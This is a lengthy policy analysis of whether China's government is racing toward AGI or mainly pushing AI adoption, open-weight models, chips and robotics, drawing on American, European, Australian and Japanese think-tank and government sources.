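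Sheehan points out that the State Council does not cite AGI as the source of the changes it expects. He also says that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency and the coordinator of the work, wrote the plan. In a sentence about jobs, the State Council asks officials to assess employment risks and steer innovation towards fields that create work. Sheehan had not seen the subject in any Chinese document of such high rank. A government that expected machines to match people at most cognitive tasks within a few years would presumably have said more about jobs.

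The same specialists doubt that the plan will work. Singer reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half year on year in early 2025 and hit a ten-year low of $4.7 billion in the second quarter. Local governments are short of cash because income from land sales has dropped. AI is also much harder to install than mobile payments were, since a hospital may need months or years to fit a model to its procedures. Sheehan notes the optimists' reply that richer places such as Shanghai and Shenzhen can pay for the early trials and that the plan gives officials political cover to experiment, but on balance he sides with the pessimists.

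If China failed to spread AI through its economy, that would not show that Beijing had a different goal. But Beijing may give this goal a lower priority than official language suggests, since it leaves indebted local governments to pay for it.

### The ChinaTalk debate

In April 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a debate on whether China was racing to develop AGI. One anonymous author wrote both sides, a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The two argue about whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading labs think it is feasible and close, whether investors are putting serious money into it, and whether DeepSeek's success changed any of this. The author counts people as "AGI-pilled" only if they expect AI to surpass humans in essentially all cognitive domains within years rather than decades.

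On government policy, the Believer cites the 2030 goal that the State Council set in 2017, the Politburo's 2023 call to develop *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the meetings that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had with Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025.

The Skeptic answers each time by pointing to what officials did next. The "AI megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan had about $300 million and paid for dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo's statement, the industry ministry named AGI as a focus of a funding round, but the projects involved data centres with just 1,024 AI chips, and the ministry listed AGI next to the metaverse. Liang's meeting with Li was reportedly about the government's annual work report, and the final report promoted AI Plus, applications of large models, and AI phones. The Skeptic also notes that in 2023 regulators made the search company Baidu wait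 months for permission to release its chatbot, which would be odd if China were racing to AGI.

The author judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. There was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, AI was one priority among many technologies, and the state had no centralised AGI project. The Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had brought new investment and high-level attention, although most of the activity that followed went into applications. The author also criticised the question for treating China as a single actor, when some start-up founders want AGI and officials mostly want practical results.

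One person wrote both sides of the debate, so it is a careful sorting of the evidence, not a contest between real opponents. The high bar helps the Skeptic, since a government could invest heavily in AGI as a long-term goal without expecting it within years. The verdict covers only China's intentions, based on what was known in early 2025, and not whether China could succeed. The author warned that the verdict might change, and said the signal would be the government or major investors radically centralising resources while altering their public tone.

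### RAND's study and Chan's testimony

In June 2025 RAND published a study of Chinese policy at every level of the AI supply chain, from chips and data centres to models, software and robots. Its analysts found that officials in Beijing discuss AI less abstractly than people in Washington do and concentrate on economic and industrial uses, though they also want military capability. Pilot zones for driverless cars and training programmes for robots fit a policy of modernising industry. They would be an indirect way to reach AGI unless the planners believed it would come from AI that learns by acting in the physical world.

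RAND judged that the policies would probably speed up China's progress despite considerable waste, for example in how AI chips reach companies. The analysts expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States. They saw computing power as the main obstacle, which state support could not easily supply while export controls lasted. Companies short of chips had to choose between better models now and a supply chain that could survive sanctions later.

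Kyle Chan (2026), the study's first-named author and now a fellow at the Brookings Institution, put the point more bluntly on 16 April 2026, at a House Select Committee on China hearing about Chinese theft of American AI. He said the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many sectors. He acknowledged that some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. But he said policymakers and the industry as a whole were running "several different AI races", in model efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical machines. As an example of the last, he cited the robot maker Unitree, which had produced more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

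He made an exception for chips, describing "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build a largely self-sufficient supply chain. Chinese-made chips had 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% before 2023. If Beijing has shown that it can mobilise on this scale for chips but has not done so for AI models, the lack of a comparable AGI programme looks more like a choice.

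Chan's evidence supports a narrower claim about AGI than the one he makes. He cites the 2017 plan and AI Plus, which show what the government has told its officials to do but not what its leaders say in private. His testimony and the RAND study are also not independent findings, since he contributed to both.

### Frontier work under other names

Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), gives better evidence than the Jamestown Foundation did that deployment and frontier research reinforce each other. She writes that state-backed labs interpret AI Plus creatively to justify research aimed at AGI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, one such lab, published work in September 2025 on a system that learns from records of its own tool use. The institute says the system found more than 100 new model architectures in two days. Its researchers presented the work partly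 in terms of the state's adoption targets. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers see as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code.

American labs would call this kind of work a step towards AI that improves itself. If Chinese labs do it without using the word AGI, the word's absence from AI Plus is weaker evidence for the diffusion view than its defenders often assume. Official language has also changed. Qian notes that the 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI separately from "general-purpose large models", which makes it harder to read the Chinese term for AGI as just another name for general-purpose AI.

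Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and does not conclude that it is racing. She describes the interest in AGI as a bottom-up movement that is slowly gaining influence at the top. Her account is consistent with the view that the state's priority is spreading AI through the economy, but it gives Americans little reason to expect Chinese labs to stay away from the frontier.

### Whether the pragmatism is sincere

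Chinese officials have good reasons to sound modest in public, because talk of a race could bring tighter export controls. ChinaTalk's Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the party's science commission, saying China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition". The Believer dismisses the remark as diplomatic rhetoric, which is fair because Ding gave up nothing by saying it.

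The China analyst Julian Gewirtz has raised the same doubt about AI Plus, asking whether its public focus on applications might hide a focus on AGI. Sheehan replies that nobody can rule this out, and that a secret programme could be using considerable resources. But he expects AI Plus to be the party's largest effort in the coming years to mobilise scarce money, chips, talent and official attention, and the plan directs them to applications. The State Council addressed it to provincial governments and ministries, whose officials will act on it, so a plan meant to mislead Americans would also misdirect China's own officials and resources.

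### Whether a chip shortage explains the preference

China may well have decided against racing to AGI because it cannot match American computing power. *China's AI runs on American chips* (80,000 Hours, 2026) puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, with the best Chinese models about six months behind. Chan concedes much of this point in *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026), attributing China's approach partly to necessity and partly to policy. Qian suspects that the shortage has also influenced theory, by giving Chinese researchers a reason to favour accounts of AGI in which computing power matters less.

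The essay in American Affairs argues that Chinese leaders may have sincerely, and possibly correctly, judged where the long-term benefits of AI will fall. It also contends that Beijing has not settled on one approach and is tolerating several. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000. A chip shortage alone would not explain why they were scattered across small and often underused sites.

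The strongest evidence for this view came after Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. According to Chan, Beijing limited imports of the chip to protect China's own chipmakers. A government in a hurry to train frontier models would have taken the chips. But the decision could also fit a slower strategy, in which Beijing accepts weaker models now to secure a chip supply that nobody can cut off, and then turns to AGI. Beijing's preference for applications may therefore last only as long as the chip shortage does.

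### Changes in late 2026

In October 2026 the party leadership and the State Council issued new guidelines. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that they widen AI Plus and again call for self-reliance in technology. The tone on advanced AI changed the following month, when the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that the article does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

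The warning suggests that people near the top of the party now take very powerful AI seriously. The ChinaTalk author could not find evidence of this in early 2025. But fearing a technology does not mean planning to build it first. The author's other signal of a race to AGI was a radical centralisation of resources. The October guidelines include measures against duplicative investment, which could be an early move to concentrate resources or another attempt to deal with the waste that Chinese industrial campaigns usually produce.

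## The view that China seeks dominance through adoption and open models

Some analysts accept that Beijing cares more about putting AI to use than about reaching AGI first, but think it is still trying to overtake the United States. They see a contest over whose models developers build on, whose technical standards other countries adopt, and whose factories and robots improve fastest. Daily Caller's *China Could Win AI Fight* (2025), a hawkish opinion piece, argues bluntly that Beijing is "competing to scale its technologies, cheaply and efficiently" and has left the search for the best technology to the Americans.

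The specialists who read AI Plus as growth policy say the Chinese government wants to make its own economy more productive. Analysts who hold the dominance view also argue that other countries will come to depend on Chinese AI and that Beijing wants them to. These claims need separate evidence, because using AI well in Chinese factories does not by itself make Brazil or Kenya dependent on China.

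### The two loops

*Two Loops*, by USCC staff analyst Ngor Luong, gives the most detailed account of how adoption could turn into dominance. It describes a digital loop among software developers and a physical loop in factories. The USCC published the paper but does not necessarily endorse it.

The digital loop starts when a Chinese lab publishes a model's weights. Developers anywhere can download the model, adapt it and upload the new version. Rival labs can build on the model instead of paying to train one from scratch, and their improvements make the next round of releases better, which attracts more developers. DeepSeek built one version of R1 on a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and ByteDance adapted another Qwen model to caption videos. In late 2025 the captioning model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models.

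The physical loop starts when a manufacturer takes one of these free models and trains it further for a narrow job, such as spotting faulty parts. The model is small enough to run on cheap equipment in the factory. As it works, cameras and sensors record data that only the factory has. Engineers use the data to improve the model, which can then take on harder jobs that produce richer data. Luong argues that each cycle costs far less than training a frontier model and does not need the most advanced chips.

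Luong has numbers for the early steps of this argument but mostly reasoning for the later ones.

| Step | Luong's evidence | How well it supports the step |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs release many open models | 32 by 2022 and 337 by 2025, against 213 and 622 for the United States | Well, though the American total is still larger |
| Developers around the world adopt them | More total downloads than American models from August 2025; over 100,000 models derived from Qwen | Well, though a download does not show later use |
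| Labs improve by building on each other's models | The DeepSeek and ByteDance models | Partly, through examples |
| Factories put small open models to work | A factory in Guangdong that uses AI for quality inspection | Weakly; Luong does not say that its model was an open one |
| Factory data improve the product | The same factory cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year | For one factory, with no sign of a repeating cycle |
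| Factory data improve later, more general models | None | Assumed |
| The advantage lasts | None | Assumed |

Open weights also interrupt the flow of data on which the argument depends. When a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the lab that trained the model gets no data back, and the company has good reason to hide its data from competitors. Luong acknowledges part of this problem, quoting Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, who wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has tried to fix this by declaring data a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour, capital and technology, and setting up a National Data Administration in 2023. New accounting rules let companies record data as assets on their balance sheets, which may encourage some to sell their data but could equally encourage others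 to guard them.

Foreign manufacturers can also use the open models. A German carmaker can download the latest Qwen model on the same day as a rival in Guangdong, so a lasting Chinese advantage would have to come from the factories. *Embodied AI*, a report from the Berlin China research institute MERICS, finds that China has the world's largest stock of industrial robots but that its humanoid robot makers depend on Nvidia's chips and software. American controls can therefore affect at least some of the physical loop. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who visited Shanghai in July 2026, came to a similar conclusion in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and colleagues. He thinks Washington underestimates China's advantage in hardware, but that software and training hold the robots back and chip restrictions hit those two areas hardest.

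### Several races at once

In his Brookings article, Kyle Chan expands on an idea he presented to Congress, that China is running several AI races. The first is for efficiency. Chinese labs use designs that activate only part of a model for each word, and they store the model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. Moonshot built this lower precision into training and produced a reasoning model that runs in a very compact format. Chan acknowledges that some Chinese labs have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which may explain part of their success with fewer chips.

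In the adoption race, companies give models away to attract developers and then charge for cloud services and support. In the race to put AI into physical products, ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have released a phone whose assistant operates other apps by itself, although the assistant has had trouble accessing WeChat and other major apps. Chinese robotaxi firms are expanding abroad.

Chan documents well what Chinese companies are doing, but not all of these races are evidence that China seeks dominance. A lab that gets more out of each chip can build a cheaper model or a more capable one, so work on efficiency doesn't rule out wanting AGI. Giving software away and selling services around it is also an old business model. The physical race supports the dominance view best, because Chinese makers of cars, phones and robots share suppliers and can manufacture cheaply at scale, which competitors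 would struggle to copy.

### Whether Washington is measuring the wrong thing

The American magazine *Foreign Policy* has twice published the argument that Washington is focusing on the wrong contest. Its column *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* appeared in May 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had topped the rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The column warned that cheap models good enough for most purposes could become global standards before Western governments noticed, and that superior technology might not displace them afterwards.

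In the autumn, the magazine ran a longer version of the case, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika summarised in Russian. The article argues that Washington judges the AI race by how well models perform, while Beijing judges it by how widely people use AI at home and abroad. At home, China collects industrial data, develops AI applications for industry and builds robots. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined, and China made about 90% of the world's humanoid robots. Abroad, seven of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter in mid-September were Chinese.

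The robot figures are strong evidence of manufacturing strength, though they do not show how many of the robots use AI. The article's evidence on AI in factories is weaker. It cites an estimate by the consultancy IDC that nearly half of Chinese industrial firms had deployed specialised models or AI agents by mid-2025. This is hard to reconcile with the industry ministry official's figure of over 30% for large manufacturers in late 2026, so the two sources are probably counting different things. The article's example of a factory that profits from its own data is Luong's Guangdong factory again, which illustrates Qian's complaint that Americans who fear Chinese AI often mistake examples for the whole landscape.

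Popularity on OpenRouter is also a narrow measure, because it leaves out companies that buy directly from a lab. Luong reports broader figures that favour the United States. Microsoft estimated that 28.3% of Americans and 16.3% of people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, although its coverage of China was poorer. RAND found that American models received 93% of visits worldwide to the websites of leading language models in August 2025. Luong warns that web traffic misses phone apps and AI inside other products, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

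Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian summary of a late 2026 article in that magazine, directly rebuts this view. American companies use cloud computing more than twice as much as Chinese ones, and the American market for business software is about ten times as large. Many Chinese hospitals and government offices that announced they were using DeepSeek in 2025 had installed it on machines that weren't connected to their other systems. Some small hospitals had no system that could collect the data DeepSeek needed, and many rural ones still kept paper records.

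If this is right, China is behind on the measure that Beijing supposedly prefers. Beijing could still be aiming for dominance, but the physical loop would run slowly in much of the economy, because a model can't learn from records that exist only on paper. The factories with the best sensors and software might still do well, and they matter most to Luong's argument.

### Why Chinese labs give their models away

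Open-weight models are central to this view, so it matters who decided to release them and why. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, offers five possible explanations and notes that several could be true at once, at different levels. For example, a company and a government can support the same release for different reasons.

The companies seem to release open models mainly for commercial reasons. Alibaba released Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business and DeepSeek published its models to attract researchers, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, while ByteDance keeps its popular Doubao chatbot closed. Price competition is also intense. ByteDance cut the price of Doubao by 99% in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days, according to David Lin's *Forged in a Knife Fight*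 (2026). A lab that can't charge much for its model at home loses little by giving it away. It may also gain foreign customers who pay it to run the model, and Graylin found that this demand had become the labs' main source of growth.

Even so, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

The state has nevertheless made openness a policy. Officials have promoted open-source software for more than two decades, including a government-funded version of Linux meant to replace Windows. In the summer of 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented China as a provider of open technology to the world, and Xi emphasised open-source AI again in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer and her colleagues write in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that open-weight models have become a geopolitical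 position for China. About 70% of the adapted models on Hugging Face are now based on a Chinese model. Beijing seems to have embraced a practice that suited its companies, which is weaker evidence of a plan for dominance than an order to release the models would be.

### WAICO

Beijing's diplomacy is the clearest sign that it wants influence abroad. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026. The reported founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Serbia and Brazil, but no major Western democracy. The next day, Xi presented the organisation as a milestone in his first keynote at the World AI Conference, China's main annual AI event. He promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union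 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

In *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models, It’s About Compute*, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations called the plan in Xi's speech an AI version of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Irene Zhang interpreted much of the speech as an appeal to developing countries, where China competes for influence. Her colleague Lily Ottinger had learned while visiting Chinese labs that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan build its own national AI.

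The United Nations had held its first global meeting on AI governance in Geneva the week before. Graylin and colleagues describe two interpretations of the timing. On the competitive reading, China wants to set standards and create dependence before the UN can agree on anything binding. On the complementary reading, WAICO would offer poorer countries much the same help with training and computing power as a fund the UN is considering. Graylin thinks Beijing's intentions are competitive but that WAICO's work will be complementary.

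That judgment seems fair, since a government that founds an international organisation in its own largest city wants influence. But influence is a much smaller ambition than dominance, and the commitments so far are small, with about 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world. Graylin describes no requirement that members adopt Chinese standards or buy Chinese products. The competitive reading will become much more convincing if the first work programme ties computing power or training to Chinese chips, cloud services or technical rules.

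### Dominance or a successful export industry

Wide use at home, cheap exports and state support for AI companies would be likely whether Beijing wanted dominance or just a prosperous industry. The two explanations predict different behavior only when influence abroad requires a sacrifice. A government seeking dominance might pay for other countries to use Chinese AI where no company could make a profit, on condition that they shut out other foreign suppliers. It might also press labs to keep their best models open when they would earn more by closing them. The clearest sign that Beijing sought dominance would be a threat to cut off updates or services during a political dispute.

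The evidence so far fits ordinary economic policy better. Chinese labs sell abroad because that is where they can make money. Lab leaders told Graylin that they faced no government pressure over whether to close their models, and they described Alibaba's choice to keep some of its models closed as a business decision. Graylin reports that local leaders, who provide much of the state's support, are judged on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. None of these measures rewards influence abroad. The evidence could change. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects Beijing to stop letting foreigners download China's most powerful models freely.

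A large market share isn't enough to count as dominance. Otherwise, Germany's car exports would have been a bid for dominance for decades. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that many winners can coexist in a contest between platforms. Dominance also requires that other countries find it very hard to switch and that the supplier's government can exploit that.

Open-weight models do badly on both counts. Developers can easily switch between them. Meta's Llama was the standard open model until Qwen overtook it, and another company could overtake Qwen. Beijing also can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a two-week delay over fears that hackers would misuse it, and developers downloaded it more than 1.4 million times. Within days, one of them had posted a version without its safeguards. Beijing could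 still exert some influence through the models' output, since Chinese models may censor political subjects, or by withholding future versions, but either would give it less power than being able to shut off a service.

The United States showed that stronger kind of power in June 2026, when it barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and the company switched the model off for everyone. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* suggests that this gave users a reason to consider Chinese models that Washington could not cut off. For a foreign government worried about dependence, a Chinese model on its own servers may be safer in this one respect.

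The dominance view is more persuasive about robots than about open models. A factory that buys Chinese robots needs spare parts, repairs and software updates for years, and replacing the robots would be expensive. Of the humanoid makers Graylin looked at, only Unitree could provide that support worldwide, and its production was still small. Analysts who fear Chinese dominance would learn more by tracking how much foreign factories depend on suppliers like Unitree than by counting Qwen downloads.

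## How European, British, Australian and Japanese analysts read China's AI drive

Research institutes and governments in allied countries work from the same Chinese documents as American analysts. In their publications since 2025, most accept that Beijing wants to lead in AI, but few say Beijing wants to reach AGI first. They disagree more about how much of the effort the state runs. Several worry more about depending on Chinese, and sometimes American, suppliers than about who wins.

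### MERICS on what the state pays for

The most detailed European account comes from MERICS, a Berlin institute. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) examines what the state does in each of three layers of the industry: chips, the software frameworks developers use to build models, and the models and their applications.

The state spends most on chips. The Big Fund, its main vehicle for chip investment, has had funding rounds of 139 billion, 204 billion and 340 billion yuan. Huawei leads what Chang and colleagues call a "national team" and has access to up to 70% of the capacity of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors.

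The government leaves the development of AI frameworks to Huawei and Baidu, with modest results. In April 2025 Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, a code-hosting site that China's industry ministry backs. They found 684 results for Huawei's framework, MindSpore, compared with more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow, which American companies originally developed.

Model developers get the least direct help, most notably local government vouchers that typically cover 20% to 50% of computing costs. Shenzhen, the most generous city, spends at most 500 million yuan a year on them.

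This is good evidence against the claim that the state runs the whole effort from the centre, and it fits Kyle Chan's view that Beijing has a Manhattan Project for chips but not for AGI. But some state help does not show up as spending. For example, Chinese regulators keep foreign chatbots out of the home market, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge helped local companies. They also finished their research in June 2025, two months before the State Council published AI Plus.

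They are firmer about ambition, writing that China's leaders see AI as a chance to leapfrog the United States economically and militarily, and that both countries "aim for dominance in AI". They mention AGI only as something that "some believe" would decide the contest, and do not attribute that belief to Beijing. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of charts, adds that 9% of all Chinese party and state documents mentioned AI in 2024. Like the word count of the five-year plan, that figure measures emphasis.

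Chang and colleagues also describe China's emphasis on self-reliance as fairly recent. Official documents used to call for international cooperation on AI, and their tone changed as Washington restricted chip sales. If they are right, part of what American analysts see as an attempt to win is a reaction to American policy.

Arcesati's view in *China's next five-year bet on AI* (2026) is close to that of the American specialists who think China's priority is spreading AI through its economy. She contrasts this with the billions that Americans are spending on superintelligence. Her explanation for Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip is more flexible than Chan's. She thinks Beijing is mixing its sources, using some foreign chips for the most demanding work while Huawei gradually catches up. She shares the American specialists' doubts about whether the strategy will work, and adds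 that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. She would judge the programme by output per worker in each industry rather than by the number of robots installed.

### A European disagreement about AGI

Another Berlin think tank, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), lists among its external publications a report that reaches a different conclusion. The report argues that China is pursuing AGI through embodiment, the approach that Hannas and colleagues studied in Wuhan. It says China is on a path to build AGI while also getting richer by putting AI into its economy. As evidence, it cites support from national and local government, and the large embodied AI centres that coastal cities and provinces have set up with leading universities and technology companies. It recommends that the United States and its allies monitor Chinese AI more closely and check Chinese claims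 against benchmarks.

MERICS analysts examined much the same policies in their report on embodied AI and were more cautious. They write that Chinese policymakers see benefits including growth, more economic and military power and "(possibly)" AGI.

The main question is what the new centres are for. Their number cannot settle this, because a province that wanted better factories would set up much the same centre as one that wanted AGI. It would help to know whether officials judge a centre by the robots it delivers or by how general its systems become. Until someone finds that out, the MERICS wording fits the evidence better.

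Researchers at British institutions, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge and Zilan Qian at GovAI, also see no crash programme.

### How the Australian technology tracker works

The best-known allied measurement is the Critical Technology Tracker from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra. It ranks countries by their published research in 74 fields, from machine learning to batteries. ASPI takes its data from the Web of Science, a database of journal and conference papers, and counts only papers in the top 10% by citations among those published in the same year. It compares papers from the same year because older papers have had more time to collect citations.

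ASPI then divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors, and divides an author's share again if the author lists more than one institution. If a highly cited paper has three authors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one at MIT, and one at both Tsinghua and Oxford, China gets 0.7 of a paper, the United States 0.2 and Britain 0.1. This stops papers with dozens of authors from dominating the results.

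The country with the most credit over five years leads the field. A lead can be very narrow, so ASPI also calculates each country's H-index, which is the largest number *h* such that the country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. When different countries lead on the two measures, ASPI considers the field too close to call.

ASPI also rates the risk that one country will come to monopolise a technology. A country has to meet both conditions for a rating.

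| Monopoly risk | Lead over the second country in highly cited papers | Institutions among the world's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 3 times | 8 or more |
| Medium | At least 2 times | 5 or more |
| Low | Anything less on either measure | Anything less on either measure |

A country therefore gets a low rating if it publishes 3.5 times as much as its nearest rival but has only four of the top ten institutions.

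The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) reports that China led in 66 of the 74 fields in the December 2025 update. ASPI placed generative AI, one of ten fields it had just added, in the high-risk group. The Strategist's article on the 2026 update, also titled *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, reports that China now leads in 69 fields and that 41 carry a high monopoly risk, up from 33. Four of the 41 are in AI, up from two, and machine learning is among the additions. China also overtook the United States, which had held a narrow lead, in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots.

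### What a research lead does not show

The tracker supports the claim that China is becoming a leader in AI research. It is poor evidence of a directed push for AGI, partly because China leads in 69 of 74 fields and has just overtaken the United States in some that include nuclear medicine and genetic engineering. A large, well-funded university system would explain this pattern without any special plan for AI.

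Chang and colleagues cite CSET data showing that China's share of highly cited AI papers passed the American share in 2016, a year before the State Council published its AI plan. The plan therefore can't have caused China's lead, but government money may still have contributed a great deal to it, since the state was already funding universities and science.

A research count also misses much of what matters at the frontier, because companies get no credit for training methods they keep secret, however good their models are. The tracker therefore probably understates the strength of the closed American labs in particular. 80,000 Hours estimated that the best Chinese models still trailed the best American ones, even though ASPI rated generative AI research as close to a Chinese monopoly.

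ASPI's analysts say that they measure research performance, not a country's overall strength in a technology, and that they treat it as a sign of future capability. Their own data give reasons for caution even about this. India now ranks ahead of the United States in 16 fields, and Iran is in the top five in eight. The United States still employs more of the researchers who write the most highly cited papers than any other country does.

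Outside experts make a similar point in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a news article on the Greek site e-mc2.gr. One says that publishing many highly cited papers does not necessarily lead to good engineering or commercial success, and gives advanced aircraft engines as an example. China ranks first in research on them and has state-owned aerospace firms and a large industrial base, but he does not think its engines have matched that rank.

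ASPI sometimes draws conclusions that its data don't support. Its 2024 report called highly cited research an indicator of a country's "strategic intent", and the article on the 2026 update describes Chinese research as "centralised" and "strategic". Beijing may well have such intentions, but citation counts can't show them, because a paper from a state-directed project counts the same as one by a professor following her own interests. ASPI's evidence for central direction has to come from elsewhere, such as its study of Chinese universities' defence links.

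A British count has the same limits. Daniel Hook, who heads the London research-data company Digital Science, found that China had come to produce more AI research than the United States, the EU and Britain combined. Digital Watch's *Report shows China outpacing the US and EU in AI research* presents this as a sign that China now leads the global AI race. But Hook's figure measures research output, which is only weak evidence of who has the best models or uses them most.

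### Propaganda and military power

The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency studies Chinese AI to assess the risk of foreign information manipulation. Its *Guided Intelligence* (2026) describes AI as a core national priority for Beijing and a "defining arena of global competition". The agency reports that major Chinese media organisations had set up units for AI-generated content by the middle of 2024. This is evidence that Beijing will use AI to shape opinion, but it has little bearing on AGI, because a propaganda unit can do a great deal with ordinary models.

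Japan's government pays most attention to the Chinese armed forces. The Cabinet approved the 2026 defence white paper on 4 August, and Robson and Kusumoto (2026) reported in Stars and Stripes that Japan planned closer partnerships with technology companies to prepare for warfare driven by AI and drones. In the official digest, *Defense of Japan 2026* (2026), the Japan Ministry of Defense calls China "the greatest strategic challenge" but bases this on China's military budget, its nuclear, missile, naval and air forces, and its activity around Taiwan and the Senkaku Islands.

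AI appears mainly in a separate chapter on new ways of warfare, which draws on the war in Ukraine. The ministry writes that AI has sped up battlefield decisions and that AI-made videos have become a more serious threat in information warfare. It also notes that Beijing's white paper on national security treats networks, data and AI as new security fields. The ministry does not say in either chapter that China wants to reach AGI first or that the state runs Chinese AI from the centre.

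In *中国における「軍事の智能化」の現段階* (2025), a commentary, Masaaki Yatsuzuka of the National Institute for Defense Studies, the research arm of Japan's defense ministry, writes that much of the Chinese military's use of AI remains opaque, which makes firm conclusions hard to reach. He attributes this to one-party rule, military secrecy and the technology itself, since the same AI can serve civilian and military users. He therefore compares evidence from leaders' statements, contracts, research and talent, and military reforms.

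The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) has published two sets of slides with different emphases. One describes military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military users, as driven from the top, and cites the central commission that the party set up for it in 2017. The other, Shao Yongyu's *中国AI産業の発展現状と将来展望* (邵永裕, 2026), treats AI as an industry that supports Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan to upgrade manufacturing. It traces that plan to foreign models, particularly Germany's Industry 4.0. The two accounts are compatible, because the party could control military-civil fusion closely and still run most AI policy as industrial policy.

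### Dependence or a race

The American commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 worried about the United States coming second. Chang and colleagues are more concerned with what Europe will have to buy, and from whom. They say they study China's drive partly to help Europeans foresee American export controls that could hurt European companies, and partly to show what might go wrong with the "EuroStack", a proposal for Europe to build its own chain of AI products. They advise Europe to avoid a costly attempt to copy China's self-reliance and to concentrate on its own strengths, such as industrial data and particular parts of the chip supply chain.

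In its articles on the tracker, ASPI shares the worry about dependence but recommends a different response. Its analysts think that in many fields the question is already how to avoid relying on China, and they want governments to spend much more on research and pool it with allies. They support Australia's negotiations to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Chang and colleagues are more sceptical of state-led technology policy. They point out that disruptive companies such as DeepSeek often start with little state support, and that attempts to make AI firms serve nationalist goals rarely succeed.

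The difference comes partly from what each group measures. ASPI counts university research, where public money matters a great deal, while MERICS studied start-ups, where it matters less. ASPI's advice could therefore be right for laboratories but wrong for companies.

Views in Washington have moved closer to those of allied analysts since 2024, as the USCC has turned its attention to supply chains and open-weight models. The largest remaining difference is that European analysts also see the United States as a supplier that might cut them off. Chang and colleagues warn that reliance on American hardware could expose Europe to shortages or even coercion. They add that Huawei's chips are not an easy alternative, because using them could be a security risk and might breach American export controls.

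## Do China's leaders mean AGI when they write about AI?

China's top leaders have rarely used the Chinese term for AGI in public, and the official texts that analysts quote most do not define it. Analysts who disagree about Beijing's aims often quote the same few sentences, so much of their disagreement is about how to translate a phrase and how much to infer from it.

### A term with two meanings

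In *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), *rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence and *tongyong* means general in the sense of usable for many purposes. The State Council used *tongyong* for general-purpose chips in its 2017 AI plan. The usual opposite of *tongyong* is *zhuanyong* (专用), or specialised, as in a system that only recognises faces. An official who calls for *tongyong* AI may want a machine that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or only something like ChatGPT, which can translate, write code and answer questions without separate training for each.

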